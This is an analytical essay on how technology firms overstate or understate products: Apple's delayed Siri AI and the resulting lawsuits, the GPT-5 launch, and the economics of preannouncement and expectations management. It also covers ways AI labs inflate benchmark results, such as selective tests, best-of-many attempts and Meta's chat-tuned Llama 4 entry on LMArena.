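Apple's defence focuses on the first row. According to Firstpost's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026), the company says there is no proof that it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected. There is little evidence of what it knew then. The former engineer joined the work only in September 2024, so their account of June is second-hand. Apple could also have sincerely, if foolishly, believed that a barely working prototype would work within a year. Robby Walker, who ran the Siri division, reportedly told staff that they had swum hundreds of miles and still not reached Hawaii, which suggests the team had been trying to deliver the features.

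January 2025 looks worse for Apple. If executives had already tried the software and decided against releasing it, then the chief executive, Tim Cook, was describing the product as closer to release than Apple's own evidence supported. But the engineer gives only approximate dates for those tests, and a difference of a few weeks would change that conclusion. The engineer is sure only that the software chief, Craig Federighi, took part, and thinks Cook "likely" did.

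In October 2024, Apple's website described Apple Intelligence as "available now" above a list that included the new Siri. This was false, whatever anyone intended, because the new Siri had not been released. The advertising industry's self-regulator investigated and recommended that Apple change or drop the claims (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims*, 2025). MacRumors (2025) reported that Apple disagreed but complied. Apple had supplied demonstrations and technical pages to show that several other features on the list worked, but according to the pension fund, it supplied no such evidence for the upgraded Siri.

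Shareholders' losses from the delay are less clear than the complaint suggests. Apple's shares fell 4.8% on the first trading day after the delay, but the US market fell 2.7% that day. The complaint also links a 9.2% fall on 3 April 2025 to a critical article in *The Wall Street Journal*, but that was the day after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, which hit Apple especially hard because it makes most of its phones in China. It is easier to believe that the delay hurt sales. In a Morgan Stanley survey, about half of the iPhone owners who hadn't moved to an iPhone 16 said the delayed rollout of Apple Intelligence had affected their decision.

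Phone buyers had a different complaint, that they had paid extra for features they didn't get. The first sued in March 2025 and seven related suits followed, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. Apple agreed to pay $250 million, and a judge gave preliminary approval in July 2026. The settlement doesn't decide what anyone at Apple knew, and the shareholder case hasn't decided that either. Apple moved to dismiss the shareholder case in February 2026, and in July the judge paused it to wait for a Supreme Court ruling in a separate dispute over the App Store, as Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *Apple Inc. (NASDAQ: AAPL) Securities Fraud Class Action* explains.

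In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would help power the new Siri. In June, Apple (2026) presented "Siri AI", which it said it had rebuilt from the ground up. The examples were close to those of two years earlier, such as finding a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message. Siri AI went on general release on 14 September 2026, 27 months after the first demonstration, and still carried a beta label. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported that, in early testing, it could answer complex questions.

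Apple eventually delivered the new Siri, called Siri AI, to people who had bought an iPhone 16 for it, except those who live in China or use an iPhone in the European Union. Apple blames EU competition rules for the gap there. Buyers could not have known in 2024 that they would wait two years, by which time their phones would be old. The more expressive voices and the most accurate dictation need newer hardware, such as the iPhone 17 Pro.

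### The build-up to GPT-5

The problem with OpenAI's GPT-5 was how much people had come to expect of it, rather than any comparable dispute over whether the product existed. For more than two years after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked vaguely about its successor. In February 2025 he said it was months away, and in April he delayed it by a few more months. In a podcast that July he described giving the model a question he couldn't answer and feeling useless when it answered, and he compared the work with the Manhattan Project. On the eve of the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*.

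When GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, Altman likened using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. The launch went badly. Some bars in the presentation's charts didn't match their numbers. The system for sending each question to the right version of the model broke down on the first day, which Altman said had made GPT-5 seem much dumber than it was. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o, which many users were attached to, and brought it back for paying customers after users protested.

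Independent testers found GPT-5 to be a good model. METR estimated that it had an even chance of completing software tasks that take skilled people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The estimate was about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released in April, and about five minutes for the original GPT-4. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but hard for machines, GPT-5 scored about 10%, behind the 16% of Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI.

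GPT-5 scored more than 25 times as high as GPT-4 on METR's measure, but only about one and a half times as high as o3. Its name suggested a comparison with GPT-4, but regular users had already used the models in between, so they compared it with o3 and the improvement looked smaller. This and the botched launch are probably the main reasons for the disappointment. When a lab releases improvements every few months, a major new version surprises users less than its number suggests.

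About a week later, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had screwed up parts of the rollout. He mainly meant the sudden removal of GPT-4o, and he didn't say that the company had oversold the new model's ability. Nobody outside the company has shown that it did so knowingly. The release was late, but only by months, and testers could check little of what the grander remarks claimed.

### Rumours and teasers in 2026

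By 2026 much of the build-up no longer came from companies. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* described how a rumour travelled on the social network X that August. It might begin with "leo", an anonymous leaker with more than 34,000 followers. "Chubby", an account with more than 130,000, would pass it on, and then writers, investors and company founders would add their own guesses. Other accounts specialized in finding traces of unreleased features, some by reverse engineering. X built a separate AI timeline to help people keep up.

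Some of these rumours were good. According to one that week, Anthropic was testing a successor to Fable 5, probably called Fable 5.1, on some accounts, and a model of that name followed. Others could not be checked. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorized that Anthropic had finished training a model he called Mythos 2 and was already using it to train Mythos 3. Accounts that aggregate AI news spread his theory with siren emojis.

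A rumour like that can have the same effect as a preannouncement, persuading customers to wait or rivals to hurry, even though the lab has promised nothing. If the claim came from an outsider with a following, the lab has no broken promise to damage its reputation with buyers, but it may still have to deal with disappointed customers.

Axios offered no evidence that labs plant these stories, and leakers have plenty of their own reasons to want an audience. Employees' posts are harder to interpret. When someone at OpenAI posted about Codex, the company's coding tool, people read it as a hint about the release of Astra, and some used numerology to try to work out the date. A post like that may be a deliberate teaser or just an employee talking about work, and the company can get the attention either way without saying which it was.

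## When does it pay to say less?

Companies also have reasons to understate how good a product is, or to say nothing about it until it goes on sale. Economists seldom study this under the name "understatement". The evidence comes from separate research on product launches, profit forecasts and trade disputes, and almost none of it concerns AI.

### Sales of the current product

A firm that promotes its next product can lose sales of its current one, as Osborne Computer is usually said to have done. In Bao's model, large firms lose the most. *Preannounced New Product Delays* (2004) cites Eliashberg and Robertson's 1988 finding that large firms may avoid early announcements because they fear losing sales of existing products and attracting antitrust trouble. In Eliashberg and Robertson's survey of marketing managers, 51% reported using preannouncements.

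This motive is weak for a lab whose subscribers keep paying while they wait. It may matter more after launch if the lab sells a cheap model alongside an expensive one, because praising the cheap one too warmly could persuade customers to switch from the expensive one.

### Rivals

Ofek and Turut (2013), in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, model an established firm and a possible entrant that are considering the same new product. Neither knows whether there is a market for it, but each has a private forecast. The established firm develops the product if its forecast is good and otherwise drops it. It then either announces that it is developing the product or stays silent, with no penalty for a false announcement, and the entrant decides how much to spend on research. The established firm always wants the entrant to spend little, since a strong rival would take sales from its new product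 or, if it has none, from its old one.

An established firm's announcement makes the market less attractive to an entrant by signaling competition, but more attractive by revealing that the firm's forecast was favorable. Which effect is stronger depends on how accurately the firm forecasts.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose there is an even chance that the market exists. If it does, the entrant would earn 100 with the market to itself and 60 if it had to share. The entrant's expected earnings are then:

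| Accuracy of the established firm's forecast | If the entrant believes the firm is developing the product | If it believes the firm is not | If it learns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 33 | 45 | 39 |
| 90% | 54 | 10 | 32 |

If the established firm forecasts badly, an announcement that the entrant believes cuts the entrant's expected earnings from 39 to 33. The established firm therefore wants to announce a product whether or not it plans one, which leads to vaporware. The entrant learns nothing from these announcements, but it would take silence as an admission that the firm had no plans, and would then expect to earn 45.

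If the established firm forecasts well, an announcement would raise the entrant's expected earnings from 32 to 54. A firm developing the product therefore says nothing and launches it without warning, a practice Ofek and Turut call suddenware.

In *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, an established firm tells the truth, which the paper calls trueware, when it forecasts well and an announcement would persuade many customers to wait. Those customers might also buy from the entrant, so the entrant spends more on research, according to the paper's technical appendix. A firm with a real product accepts this because it also gains from the waiting customers. A firm without one would only encourage the entrant to compete harder against its old product, so it stays silent.

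An AI lab that has tried a research direction probably has a good idea of whether it works. Announcing the result could save rivals months of failed attempts, which gives the lab a reason to launch without warning. But Ofek and Turut's model covers only the period before release, since after that a rival can buy access and test the product. Plans also leak, as with the rumours about Fable 5.1. When Ofek and Turut allow for leaks, the entrant sometimes puts off its research until it learns what the established firm is doing, even though it may then be late to market.

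### Information worth keeping

A firm may also stay quiet to keep valuable information from competitors. If disclosure had no downside, every firm with good news would share it, and investors would assume the worst about firms that stayed silent. The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this reasoning fails when disclosure helps competitors.

Suppose the value of firms' research is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and firms can stay silent but can't lie. If disclosure costs a firm 10, only firms worth more than 20 disclose. Investors value the silent firms at 10 on average, which is what a firm worth 20 would have left after disclosing. If disclosure costs 40, every firm worth less than 80 stays silent, and investors value the silent firms at 40. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of failure in a business where secrets are worth a lot.

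An AI lab can often publish a score without revealing its methods, so the wish to keep information from rivals gives it more reason to withhold methods than to understate a gain. It could still leave out a result that would show rivals which research to pursue.

### Targets that a firm can beat

When a listed company reports its profits, investors compare them with analysts' forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, 81% of companies in the S&P 500 beat the consensus profit forecast, according to Kiplinger's *Why You Should Pay Attention to Company Guidance*. If forecasts were too low as often as they were too high, only about half would have beaten them.

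Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, studied earnings forecasts from 1984 to 2001. Analysts tended to start out too optimistic and then cut their forecasts as the results approached. By the mid to late 1990s, they cut so far that their last forecasts before the results were too low on average. In those years more executives received stock options, and more firms barred insiders from selling shares until the results were out, so insiders had more to gain from a high share price just after the announcement.

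Richardson and colleagues found that an average firm had a 66% chance of meeting or beating the last forecast if its insiders were net sellers of shares afterwards, and a 54% chance if they weren't. Firms about to issue new shares also beat forecasts more often.

Nobody observed what managers told the analysts, and insiders may sell just because results were good. Richardson and colleagues therefore looked for forecasts that began too high and ended low enough for the company to beat. This happened in 27% of cases when insiders sold and 21% when they didn't. Guidance from managers explains this better than luck does, although analysts who overreacted to bad news would produce the same pattern.

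*Expectations Management* (Versano and Trueman, 2013) uses a model to explain why investors would reward a firm for beating forecasts that it had helped lower. In the model, profits depend partly on the firm's lasting quality and partly on temporary market conditions. Analysts know about the conditions, so investors take a low forecast as a sign that conditions are poor. If a company earns 10 when analysts expected 6, investors credit the other 4 to its quality. If analysts had expected 8, investors would credit only 2. The same profit therefore leads to a higher share price after a lower forecast.

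A low profit forecast helps a firm only if its accounts are reliable. When reported profits are noisy enough, investors use the forecast to judge how well the firm really did, so a low forecast pulls the share price down. Something similar probably applies to AI. Playing down a model before launch should help if users can quickly see how good it is, but if test results are ambiguous, people may take a modest launch post as evidence that the model is weak.

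Low guidance can reflect uncertainty rather than tactics. FIU Business, Florida International University's business school, describes a study of companies known for forecasting too low, including Apple and Netflix. The study found that uncertainty about growth explained the habit better than a wish to please analysts and big investors did.

Carrier Management (2022) reported on a University of Iowa survey in which managers typically gave lower guidance than they privately expected, partly to leave room for bad luck and partly to encourage forecasts they could beat. But a company can promise too much even when it believes it is understating its prospects. Ninety percent of the managers were at least 70% confident of meeting their guidance, yet their firms had met their initial guidance only 31% of the time.

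Firms can also say little and let other people raise expectations. Lazaridis Institute's *What impact do new product rumors and pre-announcements have?* summarizes a study by Sääksjärvi, Gill and Hultink, who collected rumours from the ten years before the launch of products such as the first iPhone and the Nintendo Wii, and ran two experiments. Ambiguous rumours made people more curious about radically new products and more willing to buy them, even if the company never confirmed the rumours. For incremental products, such as the next version of a phone, ambiguity made people less willing to buy.

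The experiments suggest that a lab with a new kind of product can stay silent and let people guess, while a lab moving from version 5.1 to 5.2 should publish details. But they measured what people said they intended to buy, which is a weaker test than sales.

### Looking weaker to a government

A company may prefer to look less successful when a government is deciding whether to regulate or help it. Watts and Zimmerman argued in 1978 that large firms attract political attention and therefore choose accounting methods that lower their reported profits. Accounting researchers call this the political cost hypothesis.

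Size is only a rough guide to political pressure, so Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, studied firms with a clear motive to understate their profits. US producers that said imports were harming them could ask the International Trade Commission for protection, and the commission considered their profits. The study covered 23 firms in five industries, including carmakers, steelmakers and shoemakers.

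Jones focused on accruals, the adjustments that turn a firm's cash flow into its reported profit. They cover things like expected bad debts and wear on machinery, so managers have to use judgement. Jones used each firm's earlier years to estimate its normal accruals with this equation:

accruals ÷ assets = a × (1 ÷ assets) + b × (change in sales ÷ assets) + c × (plant and equipment ÷ assets)

The gap between a firm's actual accruals and this estimate probably reflects its managers' choices. In the year the commission finished its investigation, the gap lowered reported profits at almost all the firms. But the sample is small, and a firm that is really being hurt by imports may have good reason to write down its assets.

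*Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, by Godsell, Welker and Zhang, examines EU firms that accused foreign competitors of selling too cheaply. According to preliminary figures Welker gave in a QSB Insight interview, *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, unexplained accounting adjustments raised profits by about 1% of assets in the years officials used as a baseline, and lowered them by about 1% in the years when the firms said they were being harmed. Together, the adjustments made the harm look larger by about 2% of assets.

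The EU bases a tariff on the amount of underpricing or the amount of harm, whichever is smaller. Welker said the profit adjustments were concentrated in cases where the tariff would be based on harm, a pattern that real distress would not easily explain. When governments review these tariffs after five years to see whether they are helping, firms adjust their profits upwards.

*The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* reports a similar result for firms under antitrust investigation. Their accounting adjustments lowered reported profits more during the investigation than in other years, while the adjustments of matched firms not under investigation stayed the same.

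Accounting rules allow a range of estimates, and these firms seem to have picked the end that suited them. An AI lab has similar leeway when it tests for dangerous abilities, because the score depends partly on how hard testers work to draw out the model's best performance. If the model scores below the risk threshold, the lab avoids extra safeguards.

### One announcement, two audiences

A lab may want to present a new model as a leap to customers but as a small step to officials. Suppose that calling the model a leap adds $200 million in sales but raises the chance of a government review from 10% to 40%. If a review costs the lab $500 million, the added risk costs $150 million on average, so the lab gains $50 million by making the claim. If a review costs $1 billion, the added risk costs $300 million, and the lab loses $100 million by making the claim. The lab breaks even at a review cost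 of about $667 million.

Now suppose the lab could also make the claim falsely. A false claim adds only $100 million, because some customers leave when they find out. The table shows what the lab gains by claiming a leap, provided that customers and officials believe it:

| Cost of a review | Gain if the leap is real | Gain if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | +$125 million | +$25 million |
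| $500 million | +$50 million | −$50 million |
| $1 billion | −$100 million | −$200 million |

If a review costs $500 million, only a lab with a real leap gains by claiming one, so both audiences can believe the claim. At $250 million, every lab would claim a leap, and customers would ignore the claims. At $1 billion, no lab would claim a leap, even if it had made one. In this example, the announcement is informative only if a review costs between about $333 million and $667 million.

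Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out the general rule in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*. In private, a speaker is honest if telling that listener the truth is in the speaker's interest, whatever the truth is. In public, the speaker is honest if the combined effect on both listeners makes the truth the better choice. The lab in the example would always tell customers in private that the model is a large advance and always tell officials that it is a small one, so neither would learn anything. In public, the two incentives can cancel out, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

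A second audience can also make a speaker less honest. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that would tell investors the truth in private but always wants to discourage a rival from entering its market. The rival can learn something from the firm's public statements if investors matter more to the firm, but investors can no longer trust those statements if keeping the rival out matters more.

Private briefings would free the lab from this trade-off only if customers believed them. The lab would then gain the full $200 million without raising the risk of a review, however much a review cost. By Farrell and Gibbons' logic, a private promise can achieve only a limited amount, because customers have little reason to believe a claim that the lab would make whether or not it was true. But the lab can give big customers better evidence, such as a trial of the model under a confidentiality agreement,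 and understate the model in public while those customers know what it can do.

This is hard to keep up for several reasons. A lab can't brief millions of ordinary users in secret, and customers and staff talk. Officials can ask for test records, and lying to them is a crime in many countries. In the US, Regulation Fair Disclosure has since 2000 restricted listed companies from giving analysts and investors important information that they withhold from the public, though it does not cover ordinary sales conversations with customers.

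Companies do seem to lower expectations privately when they can. In *Expectation management through private interactions*, Hu and Li (2025) studied private meetings between Chinese firms and analysts. When the firm had a strong motive to lower expectations, analysts who attended cut their forecasts more than those who didn't. Hu and Li attribute the analysts' cooperation to their wish for access to management and for underwriting business, which earns their employers fees for helping firms sell shares. In Versano and Trueman's model, managers push analysts' forecasts down in private and raise their own public forecasts to hide it, so restricting private talks reduces both distortions.

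The European tariff cases are evidence that a second audience can restrain understatement. Listed firms, which also had a share price to protect, lowered their reported profits less than private firms did. Godsell and colleagues found that firms raising money from shareholders or lenders also understated theirs less.

Farrell and Gibbons give an example from the 1970s, when inflation was high and many US firms kept an accounting method that reported higher profits but probably raised their taxes. One explanation is that they wanted to impress the stock market. If so, they were paying extra tax to report higher profits, so the reports were not cheap talk.

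When a firm wants its two audiences to believe opposite things, strong and weak firms may behave the same way. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, model a firm whose financing choice both investors and a competitor can see. Strong and weak firms often choose the same financing, so neither audience learns which kind of firm it faces. Spiegel and Spulber (1997), in *Capital structure with countervailing incentives*, find the same for regulated utilities with large projects. These utilities want investors to think their costs are low and the regulator to think they are high.

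Sometimes a speaker would rather be vague even if a clear public statement would be believed. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will stay at the firm unless told that the other has the job. The boss keeps both by saying nothing. A lab is in a similar position if its customers will upgrade anyway and officials will act only on a definite claim. Its best choice is then a phrase like "our most capable model yet", which doesn't specify how large the gain is.

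## How can a launch post overstate a gain with accurate numbers?

A company commits itself to more when it publishes a test score than when it writes "our most capable model yet", because other people can try to reproduce the score. Chan thinks outright fraud is rare. But a company can make a gain look bigger using only correct numbers, through its choice of which tests to run, how to run them, which rivals to put in the table or how to draw the chart.

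### Choosing the benchmarks

Suppose a new model is about as good as its main rival overall, and wins ten of twenty tests because the two have different strengths. If the launch post shows only those ten, the scores are accurate, but a reader who takes the ten tests for a fair sample will think the new model is well ahead.

Outsiders rarely know which tests a company ran and left out, but they can count the ones it published. Baack and colleagues read the main announcements of 139 releases by 11 developers in 2025 and found 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were cited by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most popular, AIME 2025, consists of problems from an American high school mathematics contest and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. Someone comparing models from two labs will often find few tests in common.

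Developers also disagree about what a test measures. The LiveCodeBench paper describes it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek and Mistral called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A company can use an accurate coding score to support a claim about general reasoning.

Known faults in a benchmark don't seem to stop companies from citing it. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it reviewed in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of that test in the 2025 announcements came after the report.

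None of this shows how often companies pick tests because their models did best on them. A benchmark may appear only once because the developer's rivals did better on it, or because it was new. Of the benchmarks surveyed, 28.1% came out in 2025 and had only months to spread. The survey includes models that produce images, audio and video, which need tests that a chatbot doesn't. It leaves out system cards, where companies often report more scores. It also covers a single year, so it can't show whether the habit is growing. Chan's suspicion about the four tests missing from the GPT-4o post is easier to check, because anyone with access to the model could run them. But even a poor result wouldn't prove that OpenAI had left a test out because of it.

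### Choosing the rivals

Readers judge a model's benchmark scores against those of other models, so a launch post can overstate a gain by comparing a new model with an outdated competitor. Anthropic's launch post for Claude 3 Opus used year-old scores for GPT-4, and Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had results. The old scores were accurate for the old model, and Anthropic added a footnote about reports of higher ones. Chan had used all of these models and still thought Opus was slightly better, so readers may have reached the right conclusion from outdated scores.

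Companies can also compare a model only with others "in its class". In its launch post *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta called its small model, Scout, the best in the world in its class and compared it with small models from Google and Mistral. It compared the mid-sized Maverick with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The largest model, Behemoth, beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on "several" science and mathematics benchmarks, but it was still in training and nobody outside Meta could test it. Elsewhere in the post, Meta limited its claim for Behemoth to "non-reasoning models", which don't work through a problem at length before answering. That excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released eleven days earlier.

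Comparing a cheap model with other cheap models is reasonable, and any such comparison needs a cutoff. But Meta chose the cutoff, and a reader may remember "best" and forget the qualification.

Even a fair comparison can use an average that hides weaknesses customers care about. Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU, against 65% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. PaLM did better in most subjects but substantially worse in coding and mathematics, and instructions to reason step by step often lowered its scores while raising those of other models. Chan reports that people now generally think PaLM was the worse model for most purposes.

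### Reasoning effort and the harness

Many current models can spend more or less time reasoning before they answer. More reasoning usually raises the score, but it also takes longer and costs more. A launch post can lead with a score from the highest reasoning setting while most customers use a lower one.

A launch post can also overstate a gain by giving the company's own model more attempts at each question than a rival's. In February 2025 xAI published a chart on which its Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini on AIME 2025. For the highest Grok scores, xAI had asked the model each question 64 times and graded only the most common answer. The chart left out o3-mini's score under the same method. On a single attempt, the Grok 3 models scored below o3-mini at its highest setting. When an OpenAI employee complained, one of xAI's founders replied that OpenAI had published similar charts in the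 past.

Anthropic handled this better when it released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Its table gave two scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model scored 72.7% in a normal run and 80.2% when it made several attempts at each bug and another model picked the most promising one. A customer who asks once should expect something like the first score.

The harness can matter as much as the effort. Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 and reported that it led on SWE-Marathon, a software engineering test. According to Huxiu's *Meta发布Muse Wonder后实测翻车* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, GPT-6 Astra was tested in OpenAI's Codex and the Claude model in Anthropic's Claude Code. The scores therefore reflect both the model and the tool. That may be just what a customer who uses the same pair wants to know, but a firm that plans to put Muse Wonder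 into its own software can't tell how much of the lead it would keep.

(Huxiu also reports that Muse Wonder then failed when a tester asked it to make an animated lava lamp, and that Elon Musk mocked it. One lava lamp is much weaker evidence than a benchmark, whatever the harness.)

### Picking the best of many

Labs usually finish training with several versions of a model and choose one. If they choose by test score and then publish that score, it will tend to be too high, because the winning version's score probably reflects some luck as well as ability.

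Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a model's true success rate is 70%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true rate, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.02, or about 2 points.

Now suppose a lab has several versions, all with a true rate of 70%, and that one version's luck has nothing to do with another's. The lab publishes the best score:

| Versions tried | Average score of the best one |
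|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.2% |
| 5 | 72.4% |
| 10 | 73.2% |
| 27 | 74.1% |

If a lab tests ten equally good versions of a model, each averaging 70%, and publishes only the best score, that score will be about 3 points too high on average. A published score of 73% would be accurate, but a reader who compares it with a rival's 71% from a single run will probably pick the wrong model. The lab can correct this by testing the winning version again on new questions, where it will average 70%.

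Reruns of one model on the same questions vary less, because only the model's answers change. Suppose the model always gets 300 of the 500 right, always gets 100 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its average is still 70%, but the standard error between reruns is 5 questions, or 1 point. The best of ten reruns would, on average, score about 1.5 points above 70%.

Picking the best of several related versions of a model inflates its score, but less than picking from the same number of unrelated ones, because related versions tend to miss the same questions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how much stronger the evidence for a lead must be to account for this selection. They estimate that 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how alike they are. Outsiders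 can't know how alike the versions are or how many there were, so instead of correcting the score, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts there could have been before the evidence no longer supported the lead.

They also checked 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be good evidence that it was better, even without allowing for hidden attempts. One of the other three leads would stop being convincing if the developer had tried as few as three versions. Neighbours in a list that long are bound to be close, so the result casts doubt on a launch post that claims first place by half a point, but not on one that claims a ten-point gain.

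### Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 shows how a company can openly pick a favourable version of its model and still mislead people. The case involved LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, a website where users type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores that work roughly like chess ratings, so a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one 10 points ahead about 51%.

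Meta's launch post on 5 April offered Maverick for download and praised its ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version in second place, but it was not the version people could download. *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*, a blog post, quotes The Verge's report that researchers found Meta had acknowledged the difference in its fine print, which described the LMArena version as optimized for conversation.

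The score was real, and Meta used the word "experimental". But a performance-to-cost ratio is only useful for a model the reader can run, and Meta's sentence combined one model's performance with another's cost. Meta knew the models were different, which makes this a clearer case of exaggeration than most.

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was tuned for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had no specific rule against customized models and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name, though nothing there warned that the downloadable model might score differently. LMArena nevertheless said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters, in a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the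 contests and added the downloadable Maverick to the ranking. By 12 April that version was in 32nd place, according to the technology news site The Decoder (2025). It added that the gaps between models were often marginal, so the fall of thirty places makes the difference in quality look larger than it was.

Meta also faced rumours that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called this "simply not true". His denial addressed a more serious charge than the one about LMArena and did not change the LMArena facts.

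In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been very upset and had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was well placed to hear what had happened, but by his own account he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving on poor terms to start a company built on a different approach.

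His remark goes further than Meta's April 2025 acknowledgment, which covered one chat version on one leaderboard. Fortune (2026) also goes further, saying Meta admitted to using several specialized versions to raise its scores. The article covered Muse Spark, which Meta released a year after Llama 4, and said the new benchmark results would make Meta competitive again if they held up in independent tests. That caveat is the kind of penalty that Choi and colleagues' model relies on, in which people discount a firm's next claim because of its last one.

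### The dispute over private testing

Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that LMArena's own rules had encouraged this. It examined data on 2 million contests and found that some developers could test many versions privately and make only the best one public. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, plus 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard.

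"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses simulations to estimate the gain from testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best score, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, while another puts it at about 50 points for 20. The paper's experiment on the real site is more useful. The researchers submitted the same model twice without telling LMArena, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models scoring in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between.

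Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models were on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study had grown out of a complaint that LMArena was showing one of Cohere's models to voters too rarely.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary, and that this assumption was arbitrary. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 private versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users voted. It also said that any developer could test privately, under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that the difference between the scores of 1052 and 1069 was within the margin of error.

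LMArena is right about the margin of error, and its estimate of the boost looks more believable than 100 points. A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, which hardly any user would notice. But it made a difference of four places on the leaderboard, and a launch post can quote the rank. A company that publishes the best of many attempts also benefits from luck within the margin of error.

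New votes correct the leaderboard score but not a launch post that has already quoted it. LMArena seems to have partly accepted this problem. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

LMArena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison found this disappointing because a company can still enter dozens of models and withdraw all but the best, so the policy rewards gaming and hides how the other models scored.

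Private testing may also help developers by giving them examples of what voters ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's final training from nothing to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. If even part of it does, training for the leaderboard raises scores much more than luck does.

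### Drawing the chart

A chart can exaggerate a gain even when every other choice is fair. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% on MMLU, and GPT-4o scored 88.7%. On a bar chart that starts at zero, GPT-4o's bar is about 2% taller. If the axis starts at 85%, it is about twice as tall. The labels are the same in both charts, but people tend to compare the heights of the bars.

A chart whose axis starts at 85% can be fair, since one that starts at zero can hide a difference that matters. If a model's accuracy on routine office work rises from 98% to 99%, the bars on a chart that starts at zero look almost identical, but the model makes half as many mistakes. The company can accurately call this a gain of one point or say that it has halved the errors. The better description depends on whether the customer has to check the work.

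The chart bars that didn't match their labels at the GPT-5 launch were different, because anyone who read the labels could see the error, and OpenAI got only ridicule from it.

### Why firms pay to influence benchmarks

According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), high scores bring labs recognition, downloads and the trust of institutions, and help with marketing.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out the economics with a simple equation:

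score = quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

Quality is how good the model really is. Bias is anything that predictably makes the score differ from the quality, such as the model having seen the questions in training or being tuned to the test's format. Validity is how well the test can tell the best models apart. When validity falls, noise accounts for more of the difference between their scores.

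In this model, a question separates two leading AI models only if it is near the limit of what they can answer and developers haven't prepared for it. As AI models improve, easier questions stop being informative, and replacements cost more because few experts can write them. Whoever pays for the replacements gets only part of the benefit. Nobody builds a test that costs $5 million and earns its maker $2 million, even if it would be worth $10 million in total to the people who rely on it.

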